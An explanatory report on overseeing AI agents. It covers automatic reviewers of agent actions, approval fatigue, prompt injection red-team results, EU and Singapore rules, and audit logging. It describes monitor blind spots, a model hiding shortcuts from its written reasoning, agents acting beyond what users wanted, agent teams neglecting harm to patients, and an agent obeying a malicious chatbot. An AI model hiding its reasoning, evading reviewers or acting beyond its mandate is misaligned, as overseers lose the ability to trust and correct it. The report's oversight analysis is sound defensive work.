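Sandboxing reduces how often coding agents ask for approval. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar pattern for Codex at OpenAI, where 9,280 of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

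People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's autonomy study covered interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

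Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who reached 750 sessions within a few months were also unusually heavy users and may have worked this way from the start.

### False approvals and false refusals

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it sometimes approves a dangerous action or blocks a harmless one. Blocking harmless actions slows work and may lead users to switch to a mode with fewer checks.

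| Reviewer | Test cases | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% of harmless actions refused |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% approved |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% approved |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% approved |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% refused |
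| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% approved |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% approved |

The rows can't be used to rank the two products, because each company chose its own test cases. The 17 per cent is also imprecise, because it represents about nine mistakes in only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. Some of the 0.9 per cent for Codex may not be mistakes, since a tired user could have approved something the reviewer was right to refuse.

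Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The first is fast and has instructions to refuse when in doubt. In tests, it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The second is slower and reconsiders only the actions that the first flagged. It reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, raising false approvals in the set of 52 from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the false approvals that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

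The reviewer in these tests saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent therefore couldn't argue for approval, and text in a web page or an email couldn't influence the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also couldn't tell where a value came from. If it checked Dana's agent, it would see a request to pay the open invoices and then a payment to an account number. Dana mentioned neither the supplier's old account nor the new one, so the reviewer would have little basis for telling them apart. A Cedar rule can distinguish them by comparing the account number with the supplier records.

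Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes. It says a 17 per cent rate of false approvals is arguably a step backwards for a developer who already reads every request closely. The later experiment suggests that few people review so carefully. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

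Data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

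Two outside companies tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the reviewer. The rate of false approvals then fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the full set, including attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the newest Claude models in bypass mode, so the result reflects the models' resistance more than the reviewer's effect. Auto-review made a larger difference with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version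 of Auto-review soon after the test.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that testers misled it. They also say it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, partly because Auto-review has no access to what happens inside the sandbox. For its own staff, OpenAI combines Auto-review with a mandatory sandbox and a list of permitted network destinations, according to *Running Codex safely*.

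### What 300 approvals a day would cost Dana

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 300 actions a day, most of them reading emails and looking up orders, and Dana spends 15 seconds approving each one:

300 × 15 seconds = 4,500 seconds = 75 minutes.

Now suppose the software asks Dana only about payments to accounts that aren't in the supplier records. If there are two a day and Dana spends five minutes on each, approvals take 10 minutes a day, which is 65 minutes less than before. Dana also has twenty times as long for each decision, which is enough to phone the supplier.

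Approving every action means that each one is checked, but only briefly. In 15 seconds, Dana can read an amount and an account number but cannot find out whose account it is. Dana also sees each action separately and may miss an invoice that the agent has split into several payments.

Attention is a further problem. If Dana caught dangerous requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 17 per cent in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent in the other 250, the average chance of catching one would be

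(50 × 17% + 250 × 5%) / 300 = 7%.

Dana knows the suppliers and answers for the money, so the real figure might well be higher.

If the company asks Dana only about new accounts, Dana never sees the other 298 actions. They could include a false invoice from a known supplier, a duplicate payment, a leak of a competitor's prices, or a payment to a stranger's account that a clerk has already entered in the records. Software can catch some of these, and the company needs those checks before it stops asking Dana about everything else.

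A sandbox would save Dana less time than it saves a developer. Most coding work happens inside one folder, where mistakes affect nobody else, but the purchasing agent's riskiest actions, paying and sending email, have to reach the outside world to be useful.

An automatic reviewer could check all 300 actions and refer only its refusals to Dana. At the 0.4 per cent false refusal rate found with Anthropic's employees, Dana would get about one unnecessary question a day. But that rate comes from coding, and a reviewer might do worse with invoices.

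### Before, during and after an action

A person can approve an agent's action beforehand, monitor the agent while it works, or review the result afterwards and reverse it if necessary. Each depends on the person having enough time, the right information, the competence to judge it, and the power to stop the agent or undo its work. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU AI Act, depend on the same conditions.

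| Condition | Approval before | Monitoring during | Review and reversal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The action can wait for an answer | The person can react before the harm occurs | Someone looks while the harm is still small |
| Information | The request shows what will change | A live view shows what the agent is doing | A record shows what changed and what was there before |
| Competence | The person can judge this one action | The person can recognise a series of steps going wrong | The person can tell a bad result from a good one |
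| Power to stop | A refusal blocks the action | An interruption also reaches any sub-agents | Someone can restore the earlier state |

Human approval suits actions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new account. In Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. A company could have a person approve every irreversible action without asking about the other 99 per cent. However, a model classified these calls from limited context and couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

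Monitoring works only if someone is watching and can react in time. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which a developer can easily follow. But the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and some companies now run agents overnight. A payment can also go through before Dana could react. Agents can help by stopping on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, although it may not always have stopped at the right moments.

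Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits code because developers can run it, test it and return to an earlier version. Claude Code's auto mode relies on this when it lets the agent edit project files without prior review. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine and finance can take a lot of effort. If Dana reviewed the day's payments each evening, a stranger might already have emptied the account.

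Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that view, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. Its evidence on approval fatigue supports the objection to requiring approval for everything. The case for monitoring is weaker, because the study measured how often people interrupted the agent, not how many harmful actions they stopped. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked.

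### Who checks when agents work in teams

Agents in a team could check one another's work, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found that they often leave problems for others to deal with. The researchers gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all nine running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

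(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal for the other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4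 points and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't vary the behaviours independently.

In some versions, another agent had to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. This didn't reliably solve the problem, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

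Naming a safety lead worked better. The project manager made one coder responsible for the finished program's safety and let that agent change any file. This worked with three of the five models. In another version, the project manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with all the coders before they started. The specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently, and it didn't make agents test more. Using both was the most reliable and brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents.

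The combination also did best when agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although one model's team still fell 8 points short of a single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a team's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference on the news task. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped Claude Opus 4.1 teams. All the models were from Anthropic, so agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

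If the purchasing agent passes invoices to a payments agent, each could do its own job correctly while neither checks whose account receives the money. The study suggests making one agent or person responsible for the whole payment. Giving an agent power over everything, as the safety lead had over the files, would conflict with least privilege. For payments, the lead would need permission only to view the invoice, the order and the supplier records, and to put a payment on hold.

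## Logging and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging and human oversight for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but Dana's purchasing agent normally would not, even if both ran on the same model behind the same gateway.

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Dana's company is a deployer if it buys an agent, and both a provider and a deployer if it builds one for its own staff.

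### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not paying suppliers. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

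*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent used in a listed area isn't always high-risk. An agent that only converts applications into a common format might be exempt, because the Act excludes narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption never covers profiling, so the provider of an agent that ranks applicants probably couldn't rely on it.

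A system's classification can also change with its use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. This would happen if Dana's company started using the purchasing agent to choose between freelancers who apply for work.

Agents sold for general office work are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An agent marketed for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk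 even at a company that uses it only to pay bills.

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover every agent. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a test of AI assistants on questions about the Act. One assistant answered that a company must keep logs for six months even if its system isn't high-risk, and the judge corrected it. The Act doesn't require Dana's company to log payments, though the company has good reasons to do so.

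### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Papers from earlier in the year, such as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), still give August 2026 as the starting date.

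Systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because companies often replace an agent's model or connect new tools, and a regulator could treat either as a significant change.

### Who must do what

The amendment left the wording of the main articles on logging, oversight and incidents alone.

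| Article | Who | Duty | Part of an architecture that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | An enforcement point that writes an audit record for every action |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it | An approval gate, a live view and a stop control that also reaches sub-agents |
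| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | A log store with retention rules |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Named approvers, alerts and a log store |
| 73 | Provider, and in some cases the deployer | Report and investigate serious incidents | Preserved logs and a copy of the agent's configuration |

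The last column lists options. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* stresses that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability but does not prescribe an architecture.

Under Article 12, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation while a deployer uses it (European Commission, *Article 12*). The article sets minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events matter. A log that lists only when the agent ran might meet part of the duty, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that it can still fail to support oversight. A recruiter who wants to know why the agent rejected someone needs to see which data and which rule led to the rejection.

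Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and halt it in a safe state. Suppose a recruiter stops an agent that has already sent rejection letters to 60 of 140 applicants. Nobody can unsend those letters. If the agent held all letters until a person released them, the recruiter could stop it before any were sent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* says that sending every action to a person for approval meets the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports this.

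Article 14 requires providers to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use, and the Act requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles because, in their reading, deployers don't clearly have to put the specified measures into practice. That seems too pessimistic given the duty to follow the instructions, though a vague instruction to "review results regularly" would still leave the deployer with little to implement.

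Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers who are employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell job applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them. A gateway or log can't give these notices on its own, so someone in the personnel department needs to be responsible for them.

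### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a recruitment agent systematically rejected applicants over 55, that could be such a breach. A single payment of 480 euros to a stranger almost certainly wouldn't be a serious incident, even if the purchasing agent were high-risk.

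The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Reports normally go to the national authority where the incident occurred, or to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the agent and its general-purpose model.

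The employer will often notice the problem first and must inform the provider. If it can't reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes over the provider's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields' description of the Commission's draft guidance. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Nightly updates to an agent's instructions could break this rule by accident, so the provider needs a way to preserve a copy of the version involved.

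The amendment didn't postpone Article 73, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. In practice, the reporting duty for recruitment agents probably starts in December 2027 as well.

Two US states have set incident-reporting deadlines for developers of the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer covered by both laws would have to plan for the shorter limits. Neither law's deadlines apply to an employer just because it uses a recruitment agent.

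### One audit record for a recruitment agent

Suppose Dana's company also has a recruitment agent that works for a recruiter named Priya. The agent proposes to reject an applicant for a warehouse job because their forklift licence has expired. The table shows a possible audit record alongside what OpenTelemetry provides for.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Developers mainly use it to find faults and delays. It records each operation, such as a tool call, as a span, and links the spans of one task into a trace. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields that a span should contain. The comparison uses the conventions as they stood in early 2026, when the project still classed them as in development.

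| Field | Example | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 UTC | Start and end of each span |
| Agent and model version | Recruitment agent 3.2, with the exact model release | Fields for the agent and the model |
| Person represented | Priya | A general user field, with no delegation chain |
| Request | Reject application 2291 | Tool name; the arguments are optional |
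| Data sources | Application form, scanned licence, job advertisement | A field for a data source's identifier |
| Rule applied | Rule 7: a recruiter must approve every rejection | The company adds its own field |
| Decision | Escalated, then allowed at 10:49 | The company adds its own field |
| Approver | Priya, who opened the licence before deciding | The company adds its own field |
| Result | Status changed to "rejected"; no letter sent yet | Optional tool result, and a field for errors |
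| Previous step | The record of the agent reading the licence | Identifiers for the trace and the parent span |

OpenTelemetry records what happened and in what order, but little about who authorized it. It was built for tasks such as finding a slow database query, which don't require knowing who approved the query. A company can add fields for authorization, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them.

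Developers also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is fine for measuring delays, but it might omit a rejection that an applicant challenges. The company would need to record every consequential action and protect the records against tampering, for example with linked hashes as in the five-plane design.

The shared trace identifier is OpenTelemetry's most useful contribution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies a common weakness in existing audit rules, which are written for one application and one transaction. When several agents share a task, an auditor has to combine logs from different organisations whose clocks may not match. If every agent passes on the same trace identifier, the auditor can find the related records without guessing from timestamps. Darapaneni and colleagues also call for a log entry each time an agent hands work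 to another. In this case, that entry would show whether a second agent had received the licence itself or only the first agent's claim that it had expired.

### Why the model's reasoning isn't enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That text may explain why the agent rejected an applicant, which a list of tool calls can't. But it is the model's own account and may leave things out, so it may not be an adequate log on its own.

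Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a model openly discussed fewer shortcuts in its reasoning without necessarily taking fewer. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning could have mistaken the change for an improvement. One training run doesn't show how often other models leave shortcuts out of their reasoning.

Suppose the recruitment agent writes that it compared all 140 applications but it opened only 60. Priya can discover this only if the software logged the agent's actions independently of the model. The log also needs to include the results of those actions, because a request to open the licence doesn't show that the file loaded. The agent might have received an error message and then reported that the licence had expired.

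### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A detailed log of recruitment contains a lot of personal data. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more of it than they need and delete it when they no longer need it, but an investigator would prefer a complete record. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 19 applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company may also need to keep logs for longer than six months, because an applicant might bring a discrimination claim later and the company would then need the record for its defence.

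One compromise is to keep personal documents out of the main log. The audit record would contain an identifier and a hash of the licence, while the scan would be stored separately, with stricter access and its own deletion date. The company could then delete the scan without breaking the chain of linked records. The hash should include a random secret value, or someone could guess a licence number, compute its hash and confirm the match. After the scan is deleted, however, nobody can check whether the agent misread the expiry date. Priya has privacy interests too, because a log of how long she spends on each approval could be used to monitor her work.

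Storage costs depend mostly on how the company saves the text. The prompt grows with each step of the agent loop. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 words, saving every full prompt means storing

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 words.

Saving only the new text at each step takes 100,000 words, about a fiftieth of what saving every prompt in full would take. The company can still reconstruct each prompt if the software also records when it shortened the text. For most companies, protecting and searching the logs will probably cost more than storing them.

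Trade secrets are harder to handle because the parties' interests conflict. The agent's provider may not want to reveal the agent's instructions, and some model suppliers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The employer may want to hide its hiring criteria from both. Articles 19 and 26 only require each party to keep the logs under its control, so there may be no complete record. Article 25 helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The recruitment agent's provider could use this agreement to learn the model's exact version and obtain records of failed calls, without access to the supplier's source code.

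### Does the Act fit agents?

There is a strong legal case that the Act already covers agents. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The Commission's published answers treat agents as AI systems, and the 2026 amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that assessment bodies may be approved to examine. The Act's duties don't depend on how a system works, so they still apply to a recruitment agent that uses tools instead of producing a ranking.

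Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents but argue that it suits them poorly, because it relies on providers being able to describe a system's purpose beforehand and on the system's risks staying fairly stable. An agent with access to email, files and a browser can move from ordering chairs to assessing applicants within an afternoon, without a new product or contract. They also cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the share might be lower now.

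This objection is weaker for agents with narrow permissions. If the purchasing agent can't open the personnel files, it is unlikely to end up being used for recruitment, and a refused request would alert the company that someone had tried to use it that way. Narrow permissions can thus keep an agent close to its declared purpose, although the Act doesn't require them for agents outside the high-risk class.

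The split between provider and deployer is a more persistent problem. A model supplier, an agent developer, the operators of several tools and an employer may all influence the rejection of one job applicant. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the model supplier can't foresee every use, while the employer sees the use but knows little about the model. *Right to History* (2026) raises the opposite case, in which one person runs an agent on a personal computer and is provider, deployer and overseer at once. Purely personal use is exempt from deployers' duties, but a self-employed builder who screens applicants this way would have no separate provider to ask for logs.

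The 2026 amendment addresses part of the problem by requiring the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing when another company turns its system into a high-risk one. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Sellers of general office agents have a strong incentive to include such a clause. A company that then used the agent for recruitment anyway would have a provider's duties but no right to the seller's help.

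## Risk limits and responsibility in Singapore's framework

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties depend on what an agent is for, so they mostly leave out Dana's purchasing agent. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) would cover it. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the framework on 22 January 2026 for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. The current version, 1.5, came out on 20 May and had a small update on 5 June.

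IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies for the May version. The framework now covers risks that arise when agents interact, such as when a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Companies should now also consider how complex a system is and whether an outside firm runs it. The update also addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far, and changes to agents already in use. IMDA added 14 case studies from companies and public agencies, and one of its own on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle financial transactions.

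Singapore's framework lists five kinds of bad outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's approach, which sorts AI systems into legal risk classes. Paying 480 euros to a stranger would be an erroneous action. It would also be unauthorised if a company rule required Dana's approval and the agent hadn't asked for it.

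### The four dimensions

The framework has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. The first is to assess and limit risks before deployment. The possible damage depends on whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Damage is more likely if the agent chooses its own steps, does complex work or reads outside material. The purchasing agent has several of these risk factors because it reads outsiders' email, moves money and sends messages that nobody can recall. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some jobs better than an agent, and paying routine invoices may be one of them.

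If the company still wants an agent, the agent should have only the tools and data it needs, a set procedure to follow, and a way for staff to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and an entry in a central register, so that the company can find and remove unused agents. An agent's permissions should expire. They should also never exceed those of the person who grants them, which applies Tallam's attenuation rule to the start of the chain. IMDA also recommends that permissions be non-transferable by default, so the purchasing agent couldn't pass its permissions to a payments agent, which would need its own.

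To make people accountable, a company has to divide up responsibilities and decide which actions need approval. IMDA lists payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions that need it. Read literally, this means Dana would have to approve every invoice and email, and so many requests can cause fatigue. Elsewhere, however, IMDA gives payments above a set amount as its example, so a company has some room to choose which actions need approval. The May version also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. As with the high acceptance rates in Claude Code, these figures alone can't show whether people have stopped reading the requests.

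IMDA prefers technical controls that are built into the surrounding software as fixed rules over instructions in a prompt, especially for risky actions. It accepts checks by a model for problems that no fixed rule can describe, such as harmful content. Before deployment, companies should test the whole workflow repeatedly. For Dana's agent, that includes checking whether it calls the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should.

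Companies should then introduce the agent gradually. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, did this with coding agents from October 2025. At first, only its own staff used them, on less critical systems and without MCP servers. By May 2026 it was starting to extend access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. Companies should review later changes to an agent in proportion to their risk, with a light review for a reworded prompt and perhaps a full one for a new model.

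The last dimension concerns users, who should know what the agent can do, what data it can see and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff who work with an agent every day also need training in its common failures. IMDA warns that they may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. If nobody in Dana's department can still pay a supplier by hand, payments stop when the agent is down.

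### Who is responsible for what

Among the companies behind an agent, the May version separates platform providers from system providers, which build the agents themselves.

| Party | In Dana's case | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Meet the contract's terms on security, performance and data protection |
| Platform provider | The service on which the agent runs | Offer controls such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls |
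| System provider | The firm that built the purchasing agent | Disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data |
| Deploying organisation | Dana's employer | Answer for the agent's actions, set its limits and approval points, monitor it and inform users |
| User | Dana | Follow the company's rules, attend training and report faults promptly |

IMDA treats outside suppliers as one group, so the division among the top three rows is only an illustration. Suppliers' responsibilities also depend largely on the terms the deploying organisation negotiates with them. A small company can rarely change a large model developer's terms. If it can't, IMDA suggests choosing another product or narrowing the agent's job, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from it. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own system.

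IMDA suggests that leaders in the deploying organisation decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while security staff set basic protections and look for weaknesses. None of these groups is obviously responsible for the list of supplier accounts, which the safety of Dana's payments depends on. The company would have to assign the list to someone in its finance department.

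Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If a company's agent leaks personal data, data protection law applies whether or not the company followed IMDA's advice. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* gives the example of exposed patient records, which a healthcare organisation in Singapore would have to report to the data protection authority within three days. Following the framework might help a company argue that it took reasonable care, but IMDA doesn't promise that a court or regulator would agree.

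### Three cases from the May update

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent built on its own product. Before launch, Dayos rated each kind of ticket by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

The agent resolves 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. It proposes a solution, and the employee who sent the ticket confirms it or objects. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent looks for the cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it before anything changes. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and releases of new software.

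Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no figures on mistakes. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic tickets every two weeks, and Dayos argues that errors in these tickets do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That seems too optimistic for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but by then someone may have copied the files. Confirmation by the employee who requested the access also doesn't protect against a dishonest request.

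Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. The agent calculates salaries and contributions, checks expense claims and pays staff. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits and a maximum for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A protected area of the hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. Salaries and account numbers stay in that area, and the agent receives only reference codes.

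Like a payment tool that accepts only order numbers, this design would stop the supplier's email from redirecting a payment unless somebody had already changed the account in the protected records. The limit on the total is also loose. If base salaries came to 200,000 euros and the margin were 5 per cent, a transfer could be 10,000 euros too high and still go through. The director authorises the whole run in advance, and the case study mentions no approval of individual payments. It also reports no results, such as errors, blocked attempts or time saved.

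Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA and GovTech, provided the most useful evidence because they described failures. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and can therefore do almost anything a person can do in a browser. In one test, an agent filling in applications for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but it included them in a significant number of cases. Its written reasoning sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had.

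In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to open arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. People reviewed the agents' behaviour during the tests. IMDA suggests more specific instructions for the first problem and lists of permitted websites for the second, but it doesn't report failure rates or any results with these remedies in place.

### From what an agent can do to a list of controls

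For more detailed controls, IMDA refers companies to GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. It starts from capabilities, the actions a system can carry out on its own, such as running code or making payments. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains that the framework doesn't start from tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things, so separate controls for each tool would be too detailed and soon out of date.

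ARC's draft register contains 46 risks. Some apply to every agent because they come from its basic parts, such as the model, or from the system's design. Others apply only to agents with a particular capability. A team rates each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that reach thresholds set by the company. It then looks up the recommended controls for those risks. Level 0 controls are mandatory, level 1 controls should be adopted or adapted, and level 2 controls are for high-risk systems. Finally, the team decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

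One example starts with 38 risks for a research agent that searches the web. Ten reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. The example isn't reliable enough to copy, because two of the ten risks don't appear in the published register and the paper's appendix rates another of the ten as not relevant.

Dana's agent has the capabilities that ARC calls business transactions and official communication. Official communication includes sending emails autonomously, according to GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*.

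| Capability | Risks in the register | Recommended controls, with their levels |
|---|---|---|
| Business transactions | The agent makes a payment outside its approved limits, or somebody obtains its payment credentials | The user confirms every transaction (1); the agent only proposes payments and separate software makes them (1); someone confirms through another channel when there are signs of risk (2); software looks for fraud (2) |
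| Official communication | Recipients don't realise that an agent wrote the message, or the agent makes false promises | A person approves sensitive messages (0); the agent uses templates for standard processes (0); recipients have another way to reach the company (1); messages state that an AI system wrote them (2) |

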